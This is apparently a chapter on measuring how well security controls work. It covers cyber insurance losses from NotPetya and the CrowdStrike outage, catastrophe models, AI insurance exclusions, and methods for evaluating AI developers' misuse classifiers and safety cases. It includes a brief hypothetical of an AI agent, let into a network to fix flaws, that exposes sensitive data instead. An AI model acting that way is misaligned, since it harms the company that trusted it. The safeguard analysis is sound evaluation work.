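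The policy could be right even if it increased the risk. Suppose that taking off shoes takes 1.8 million passengers a day 30 seconds each. That is about 5.5 million hours a year, worth about $164 million at $30 an hour. If there is one attempt a decade and a successful attack would cost $50 billion, the old rule was worth the time only if it lowered an attempt's chance of success by at least 3.3 percentage points. The inspector general could help estimate the actual reduction by running the same tests with shoes on and with shoes off. About 80 tests of each kind would have a four-in-five chance of revealing a difference between detection rates of 20% and 40%.

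## Insurers and cyber losses that strike many firms at once

Insurers have a steady supply of losses to count because customers must report a loss to be paid. In 2002, Soo Hoo predicted that this would solve the measurement problem. Insurers would use claims to build actuarial tables, each organisation's security rating would then determine its premium, and "metrics of safeguard efficacy" would emerge. Soo Hoo called these advances inescapable because they did not depend on organisations volunteering their data.

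About half of this came true. By 2022 companies were paying $12 billion to $14 billion a year for cyber insurance, according to *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain 2023), a report for an association of insurance chief executives. Specialist firms scan companies' public systems for weaknesses and sell security ratings to insurers, and some insurers and brokers have published which controls are associated with fewer claims. But they work from private records, and the industry has no shared table of how well each control works. The German Marshall Fund's *Quantifying Risk* criticizes the industry for failing to act after a government working group of insurance experts described the necessary data in 2015. Claims alone also don't show how many customers without a claim were using the same controls.

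Even complete records would not have been enough, because they say little about rare events that hit many customers at once.

### A hundred claims or five thousand

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect 100 a year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In 95% of years it will get about 80 to 120 claims. The average cost is $1,000 per policy. If the insurer charges $1,300 per policy and has no other expenses, it will lose money less than once in 500 years.

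Suppose the average is still 100 claims a year, but half of that average comes from an event that happens once a century on average and hits half of the policies. In most years the insurer receives about 50 claims and makes $8 million. In the year of the event it receives about 5,000 claims, which cost $500 million and wipe out about sixty years of profit. Losses that strike many parties together because of a shared cause are called correlated losses.

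Selling more policies doesn't help. With a million policies, independent claims would vary by only about 1% from year to year, but the shared event would still hit half of the customers. *DP Insurance* (1988), a guide for managers of data centres, listed as one condition for insurance that no single event should be able to destroy everything the insurer covers. Insurers of buildings can meet this condition by spreading their policies across different regions. As RMS's *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020) points out, they know that no single earthquake will strike both Japan and California. Geographic spread doesn't ensure this for cyber insurers, because firms on different continents can run the same software.

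Insurers can also charge too little if they rely on claims records. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the once-a-century event. An insurer that set its price from those ten years of claims would expect 50 claims a year and charge half of what it needs.

Years without a shared event can mislead buyers of controls in the same way. A control that halves the independent claims and does nothing about the shared event would appear to cut claims by 50% in almost every year. But it lowers the expected number only from 100 to 75, because half of the expected claims come from the shared event. Spare systems that run on different software might look useless until such an event happens.

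### NotPetya and the war exclusion

The costliest event of this kind for insurers so far began on 27 June 2017. Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian firms used to send tax data to the government, and hidden malicious software in its updates. The software, known as NotPetya, scrambled files and left computers unusable. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia. At the American drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and eventually over 40,000, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It entered Merck through a server that fetched updates automatically, a practice that usually protects firms.

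Pain puts the total loss at more than $10 billion, of which insurers covered around $3 billion. Merck put its damage at about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023). Most of the insured loss fell on ordinary property policies. The insurers that sold them had often neither intended to cover cyberattacks nor charged for doing so. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

Merck had property policies against "all risks", with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of its insurers refused to pay, because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya, which Merck disputed. The insurers argued that "hostile" covers any act of ill will by a state. In May 2023 New Jersey's Appellate Division ruled that the exclusion requires military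 action, so it did not apply to an attack on a supplier of accounting software, whoever had ordered it. Eight insurers, still contesting about $699 million, appealed to the state's supreme court and settled with Merck in January 2024.

The judges also quoted an earlier ruling that war exclusions exist to remove the insurer's liability where "it is impossible to evaluate the risks". An insurer that cannot estimate a loss can decline to cover it, but the customer still bears the risk.

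### The CrowdStrike outage

The next large test came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare firms lost $1.94 billion of the total and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

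Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because many large companies had high deductibles and low limits. Parametrix sells insurance against outages and gains if companies notice how little their policies cover, but the broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured (Gorelick, 2024). Another reason, according to Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025), is that cyber policies usually start paying for an outage only after a waiting period of several hours, and companies had restored 90% of the computers within 12 hours.

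The outage did little financial harm to insurers. *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses* (Cohn, 2024) reports that Beazley, a major cyber insurer, left its profit guidance unchanged and that the ratings agency Fitch expected no major financial impact on the industry. But if Parametrix was right, the companies themselves bore between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion, so measuring the outage by insurance claims would have missed at least 80% of the harm.

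CrowdStrike's product is itself a control, of a type that Marsh McLennan had linked to fewer claims. Suppose such a product prevents 30 claims a year among 10,000 firms, but has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes 2,000 claims. The fault adds an average of 20 claims a year, so the product's average net benefit is only ten fewer claims a year. A study that covered only years without the fault would measure a benefit of 30.

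### Models of disasters that have not happened

Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which engineers first developed for hurricanes and earthquakes. Pain describes how specialist companies build them for cyber losses. Experts invent scenarios, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and judge how likely each one is. The modellers then use data on each insured firm's size, industry and technology to estimate which firms the event would affect. Some borrow methods from epidemiology to model how malicious software would spread between firms. The modellers then estimate each affected firm's loss and how much of it the policy covers.

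A computer simulates thousands of years this way and ranks them by total loss. Out of 10,000 years, the 50th largest annual loss is the "1-in-200" loss, and insurers have a 0.5% chance of losing at least that much in a given year.

Guy Carpenter ran the three longest-established models on the same representation of the world's cyber policies in 2024, which brought in an estimated $16.6 billion in premiums.

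| Model | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate of the 1-in-50 loss is 3.7 times the lowest, while for the 1-in-200 loss it is 2.3 times the lowest. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* reported the same pattern in an earlier comparison. The pattern is odd because one would expect forecasts to differ more for rarer events. The smaller gap for the 1-in-200 loss doesn't show that those estimates are accurate, because nobody has observed an event of either size.

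Some of the disagreement concerns facts that modellers could look up. At least five companies tested their models on 46 American firms in 2019. According to RMS (2019), one of the participants, one company put a firm's revenue at $750 million and another put it at $75 billion. Even with one outlying model excluded, the highest estimate of the 1-in-100 loss was 4.1 times the lowest.

The rest is mostly a matter of judgment. For *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), Guy Carpenter ran updated models on the same sample of 50,000 policies it had used the year before. Guidewire had removed some of its most severe events to keep the scenarios plausible, which lowered its loss estimates considerably. CyberCube had decided that the largest events would hit more companies, which raised its estimates. No catastrophe had happened between the two runs to show which company was right.

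A manager at Guidewire argues in *Behind the Firewall* that each year without a major event "tells us something too", but each such year provides very little evidence. CyberCube's figures imply at least a 2% chance per year of a loss above $20 billion, while Moody's figures imply about 0.5%. If the choice is between 2% and 0.5%, a decade without such a loss is only about 1.2 times as likely at 0.5% as at 2%, and it would take almost 200 years without one to favour 0.5% by 20 to 1.

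Past data can also make the worst events look impossible. RMS warns that anyone who extrapolated from past cloud failures would probably conclude that an extreme outage cannot happen. Modellers may also leave out a type of event. After the CrowdStrike outage, Guy Carpenter urged them to account properly for accidents, which they were not yet doing.

These models can estimate how much a control reduces catastrophic loss because they account for factors such as backups and how quickly a firm installs updates. But the estimates largely reflect what the experts assumed about those factors. In the sample of 50,000 policies, fewer than 10% came with information on the customer's technology.

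### Limits, exclusions, bonds and backstops

Insurers protect themselves mainly by limiting how much they can lose. A policy with a $5 million limit costs the insurer at most $5 million, even if the customer loses $50 million. But each limit applies to only one policy, and a single event can trigger claims on thousands. Pain cites an estimate that the limits on all cyber policies totaled between $360 billion and $500 billion, at least 25 times the premiums for 2022.

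Insurers can use exclusions to avoid covering events that strike many firms at once. After the Merck ruling, attention turned to new war exclusions that insurers had proposed, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Excluding attacks by states makes the remaining risk easier to price, but someone has to establish who carried out an attack, and a customer may not know for years whether its losses are covered.

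Insurers can also pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors deposit money and receive interest, and if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the deposit. If a $100 million bond has a 1-in-100 chance of paying out in full each year, investors lose an average of $1 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 25, they lose $4 million. Investors who can't tell which is right will demand a high rate of interest. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because a storm in Florida seldom affects their other investments, but a cyberattack that halts thousands of companies might. Pain describes the market for cyber bonds as small but maturing.

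Under a government backstop, taxpayers would pay insurers' losses above some threshold. Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* recounts that the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and that insurers restricted cover until governments stepped in. Pain argues that taxpayers would probably have to pay for a cyber catastrophe anyway, so governments should make the arrangements beforehand. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from an association whose members would benefit. But insurers with capped losses have less reason to care if all their customers depend on the same supplier. A government could charge insurers for the protection, but to set a fair price it would need to know the probability of a catastrophe, and the models give conflicting estimates of it.

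Pain also discusses making technology companies liable for insecure products. That would put the cost on the firms best able to prevent a shared failure, though even a large software company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

### Has the market coped?

Cyber insurers have survived several shocks. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices and demanded better security from customers, and the market kept growing. An attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023 hit about 2,620 organisations and cost insurers roughly $500 million, by Guy Carpenter's preliminary estimate. CyberCube's 1-in-200 loss of $45.6 billion is far larger, at 2.8 times a full year of cyber premiums. Insurers lost more to Hurricane Ian in 2022, between $50 billion and $65 billion, but that loss fell on the much larger property insurance market.

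Luck also limited the losses. Pain recalls that in May 2017 a researcher happened to find a "kill switch" that stopped the WannaCry ransomware from spreading. The shipping company Maersk recovered from NotPetya because one subsidiary had been offline when the attack began. In the SolarWinds attack, malicious software may have reached 18,000 companies. But the attackers wanted to spy on their victims, so insurers lost only about $90 million, far less than sabotage would have cost.

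Guy Carpenter (2025) reports a model in which a 1-in-100 event in the United States would cost insurers $9.9 billion, 2.5 to 3 times as much as NotPetya in 2025 terms. Including ordinary claims, insurers would pay out $1.74 for every dollar of premium that year. Individual insurers have had years that bad, but the market as a whole has not. The market's record is good evidence that it can handle ransomware and medium-sized events, but almost no evidence about how it would handle a catastrophe. The record also overstates how well insurance has protected policyholders, since insurers came through the CrowdStrike outage largely by not covering it.

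### AI-driven hacking and AI exclusions

AI may make both ordinary attacks and shared disasters more frequent, but cyber insurance prices have not risen. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, reported in September that American cyber insurance was still getting cheaper even though claims were taking up a larger share of premiums. A month later Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found that warnings from the head of JPMorgan had not affected prices either. Some insurers think such warnings go too far. Sclafane (2026), in *Mythos Myths*, quotes the insurance chief executive Jim Williamson, who believes the media exaggerate the threat and defenders have more advantages than attackers.

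Williamson may be right, but low prices are weak evidence for that view. If AI raised the chance of the shared event in the earlier example from 1% to 2% a year, the expected number of claims would rise from 100 to 150, but insurers would still see about 50 claims in 98 years out of 100. Insurers competing for customers could keep cutting prices for years before they noticed the change.

Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In one difficult case, a company lets an AI agent into its network to fix flaws, and the agent exposes sensitive data instead. There may be no hacker and no unauthorised access, so the policy may not apply. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations,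 the kind of loss they find hardest to price.

Other types of insurance are less settled. A 2026 study by the research organisation RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the last group is the largest. Those insurers may be silently covering AI losses, as property insurers did with cyberattacks before NotPetya. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI, but RAND had no data on how many have done so.

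In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. The article also states that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, though a list of incidents leaves out any that the controls prevented.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover, they argue, and is now a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. (Guy Carpenter gives that figure for the whole world.) The comparison is good evidence that insurers can learn to sell a new product, but weaker evidence that they can handle correlated losses, which cyber insurers have not yet faced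 on a large scale. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that such losses are a particular danger with AI because so many companies depend on a few model providers. It still expects that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

Insurers would also have to record the right data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but that it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. The insurer Allianz says that most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them. Unless insurers start recording which AI systems and safeguards their customers use, another twenty years of claims will not show which safeguards work.

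## Claims that an AI safeguard prevents catastrophe

Insurers have almost no data on how well AI safeguards work, so the main evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that people could misuse their models to attack important computer systems or make biological weapons. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests and run misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block the harmful ones.

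### What the developers say

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

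OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". An internal group reads a report on the safeguards, judges how much risk remains and advises OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its advice. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards.

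Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue training their most capable models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star". In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current rules. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees can use the model and another before the public can, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Outside parties also test the protections against misuse.

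### Five questions for "very small"

None of these promises includes a number. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a yearly chance of one in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while a chance of one in a million means one. Either chance could count as "very small". The promises also describe the remaining risk rather than how much the safeguard reduced it, and a weak model might pose a very small risk without any safeguards.

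OpenAI comes closest to naming the attackers. It defines High capability in biology by whether a model would meaningfully help novices with basic technical training. But that definition describes the model rather than its safeguards, and a safeguard that stops novices may not stop trained scientists.

The percentage a safeguard blocks also depends on what the developer counts. A classifier that blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests has a block rate of 99%. It would still have prevented no harm if the 990 came from curious people who would never have acted on the answers and the other ten came from a group preparing an attack.

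Anthropic's pause is evidence that a safeguard can fail its standard, which makes the standard more credible. OpenAI has also delayed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, EconoTimes reports. But if Anthropic announces that its classifiers are good enough, outsiders can check this only if they know the standard, and the passage CyberScoop quotes does not specify one. Standards can also change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had three new versions between late April and early July. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks small. Mowshowitz agrees, however, that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

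Developers profit when they release a model, so they gain from finding that its safeguards work. An announcement that delays a launch is more believable because it costs them money, although it can also improve their reputation. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Independent testers can help, and Anthropic has given three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with METR and three other organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

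### What a safety case can show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases for AI, quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. A developer might argue that its model is safe to release because a classifier blocks dangerous requests, staff notice when it stops working, and they can repair it before anyone does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which one to attack.

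This structure also makes it hard to be confident in the whole argument. If an argument needs ten claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.9% sure of each claim. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out this difficulty in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and add that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence without good reason.

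Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. They looked at five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands how the finished models work.

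### Splitting an attack into steps

Measuring how much a safeguard reduces risk requires estimating the harm with and without it. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, propose doing this in six steps. They choose a scenario, break it into measurable factors, and estimate those factors for attackers who don't use AI. They then choose evidence of what AI can do, such as test scores, and ask experts how AI with those scores would change each factor. Finally, they combine the answers into an estimate of yearly damage.

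In an invented example, criminals attack small firms. Without AI, an attack must get through four steps, with success rates of 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, so it succeeds 5% of the time. AI raises the first rate to 80% and the overall rate to 8%. It also slightly increases the other factors. The safeguard only stops AI from helping with the first step.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the safeguard |
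|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $60 million | $37.5 million |

The safeguard prevents $22.5 million of damage a year. Its developer could truthfully say that it cuts total damage by 38%, removes 56% of the damage AI adds, or removes 100% of AI's effect on the chance of success.

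Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Much of the method comes from existing cyber risk analysis. Like FAIR, it multiplies how often losses happen by how large they are, and it shows uncertainty with ranges and Monte Carlo simulation. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The new part is the link to AI, which relies on two tests of hacking ability: Cybench, a set of contest problems, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid people to find. The researchers asked, for example, how likely an attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI model that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty.

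For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took eight weeks and about $10,000, so the researchers used language models in place of experts for the other scenarios. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

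The estimates were very uncertain. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the test problems got harder. In the scenario both groups assessed, the language models gave lower risk estimates than the humans, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also had no good way to check the numbers, because there is little data on harm that can be directly linked to AI. OpenAI's description of Astra suggests that attackers with the strongest models could now do much more than those the experts considered in 2025, so the results for more capable AI are probably more relevant.

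The method is useful mainly for showing what a developer would have to estimate. Murray and colleagues write that developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. Since nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it. As Murray and colleagues point out, a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is also much easier to refute than one that it will rise "significantly".

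### Asking for the answer directly

One objection is that it might be better to show experts an AI model and ask them how much damage it will do each year. They could then account for profitable attacks attracting more attackers, victims improving their defences, and the easiest targets running out. The nine models treat their factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same. In the example, if firms respond by spending more on security and the chance of success rises to 6% instead of 8%, the yearly damage with AI is $45 million instead of $60 million. A mistake like this could be larger than all the errors in the experts' answers.

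SaferAI's researchers replied that experts found narrow questions easier to answer. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. But experts who agree on every narrow question may still disagree about the total, probably because they disagree with how the model combines their answers. The model's estimate would not show that disagreement, even though it matters most.

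Nobody has compared the two approaches on this problem, and the researchers would like to use both, which seems right for estimating the total damage. The breakdown is more useful for judging a safeguard, because a misuse classifier acts on particular steps of an attack, and testers can measure its effect on those steps. An expert who is asked only for the total has to guess that effect as well.

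### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

Splitting an attack into steps requires knowing what the attack is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main difficulty with AI is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A drug regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like. With AI, some possible harms have never happened, and there are others that nobody has thought of.

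One proposal divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It aims to keep moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams start again.

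Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating losses from a kind of attack that has never happened. The US government gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks them to estimate their losses. One description specified the street corner, time and wind direction for a car bomb that scattered radioactive material in central Atlanta. From these details, insurers can work out which of their customers would be in the path of the dust.

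Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent of each other. This makes sense, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may come to think it is likely. They also expect the process to reduce some fears, since a vague threat can seem less plausible once someone has to explain each step.

No list of catastrophe scenarios will ever be complete, which limits what anyone can claim for a safeguard. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a safeguard cuts this to 0.1%, a reduction of 90%. If scenarios that nobody has thought of add another 0.5%, and the safeguard does nothing about them, the true risk falls from 1.5% to 0.6%, a reduction of only 60%. The developer can't calculate the 60% figure, but it can say that the 90% applies only to the listed scenarios.

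### Three years without a catastrophe

Insurers learn which controls work by comparing claims, but a developer whose safeguards have never failed disastrously has nothing to compare. Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of having none in T years is e^(−λT), which is 5% when λT is about 3. After T years without a catastrophe, we can therefore be 95% confident only that

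λ < 3 / T

Three years without a catastrophe rule out an average of more than about one a year. Ruling out an average of more than one per thousand years would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the AI models and the attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have a billion conversations a year with a model, three years without a catastrophe amount to three billion safe conversations. That puts the rate of catastrophes below one per billion conversations, which is again one per year.

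This limit applies to the rate of catastrophes, and the effect of a safeguard is even harder to detect. If catastrophes would happen once every ten years on average without the safeguard, there is a 74% chance of three years without one. If the safeguard halves the rate, the chance is 86%. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on estimates of that risk. But for most of those years, attackers did not have models as capable as today's.

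Aviation has the same problem with rare events. American rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues describe. A fleet of 10,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have to go a century without such a failure to show from its flight record that it meets this limit. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how they could fail together, and add backups. They can do this because they know what the parts are and how they interact, which AI developers don't know about their models.

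Claims data could still be useful for smaller harms. If criminals regularly use AI for fraud or ordinary break-ins, a developer may be able to show that a new safeguard reduced those crimes. That would not show whether the safeguard would also stop a biological attack, because the attackers, their skills and the information they need are different.

### Lessons that carry over

Other lessons from information security don't require many disasters to count. Herley's advice to state in advance what would refute a claim works well for AI safeguards. A developer could claim that fewer than 1% of skilled testers, given a week each, will get useful help with a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. If two of the first 20 testers succeeded, the claim would probably be false, because if it were true, the chance of two or more successes would be less than 2%. To support the claim with 95% confidence,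 the developer would need about 300 testers in a row to fail. That is expensive but possible, unlike a 3,000-year wait. The claim also covers only skilled testers with a week each, so it would not show that a government laboratory with a year would fail.

Developers should also measure how well the safeguard works in real use. Airport screeners did better when they recognised the testers, and the firewalls in FAIR-CAM's example were fully effective until they failed. A classifier might block 99% of harmful requests in the laboratory but run on only 95% of them in the real product. It would then block about 94% of them. If human reviewers have to act on its warnings, tests should include the reviewers and be unannounced.

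Proxies can mislead as badly here as they do with software flaws. Touzet and colleagues stress that a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. The number of blocked conversations is no better as a measure of risk. Suppose 30 in every million conversations are harmful, and a classifier blocks 90% of these and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a billion conversations, it blocks 27,000 harmful ones and about a million harmless ones. The developer could report blocking more than a million suspicious conversations, even though over 97% of them were harmless.

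Displacement is also likely, since blocked attackers may get equally good help from another company's model. The share of attackers a safeguard stops can therefore overstate the share of attacks it prevents.

Like cyber insurers, developers should expect failures to happen together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If both have the same blind spot, for example because the same team trained them on the same examples, as many as 10% could get through.

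### What developers can do that firms can't

An AI developer has an advantage over a firm trying to measure its firewall, because it can see every conversation on its own service, including the ones its classifier missed. Suppose the classifier correctly blocks 27 harmful conversations per million, and reviewers who read a random sample of a million unblocked ones find three more that it should have blocked. The classifier then catches about 27 out of 30, or 90%. Because the reviewers found only three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%, but a larger sample would narrow this range. Microsoft estimated break-ins to its accounts in a similar way, but with a much less complete view of the attackers. The method fails if reviewers can't recognise a dangerous conversation. The developer also can't see what people do with the answers, or with any model they can download and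 run themselves.

Developers can also run randomised trials quickly. To compare two versions of a classifier, a developer could write realistic test requests and send each one to a version chosen at random. If one version misses 10% of them and the other misses 5%, about 430 requests per version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the effect of better multi-factor authentication on breaches would take a year-long trial with thousands of firms.

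Trials with people are slower, but they can measure how much a safeguard hinders people who are trying to cause harm, which a block rate cannot. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by RAND in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The models of that time were far weaker than today's, so the result is out of date, but a developer could use the same design to test a safeguard. In a secure setting, the developer would give some teams a model with the safeguard and others the same model without it, then have experts grade the plans without knowing which team wrote them. Like a capture-the-flag exercise, this trial would not show how many people are trying to cause harm.

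A developer that runs its model on its own computers can also install a better classifier for all of its users in one day, or withdraw the model, whereas companies can take months to fix a software flaw. A faulty update can spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. The developer can limit the damage by giving an update to a small, random share of users first and repeating its tests before everyone else gets it. This would also show whether the update works better than the version it replaces.
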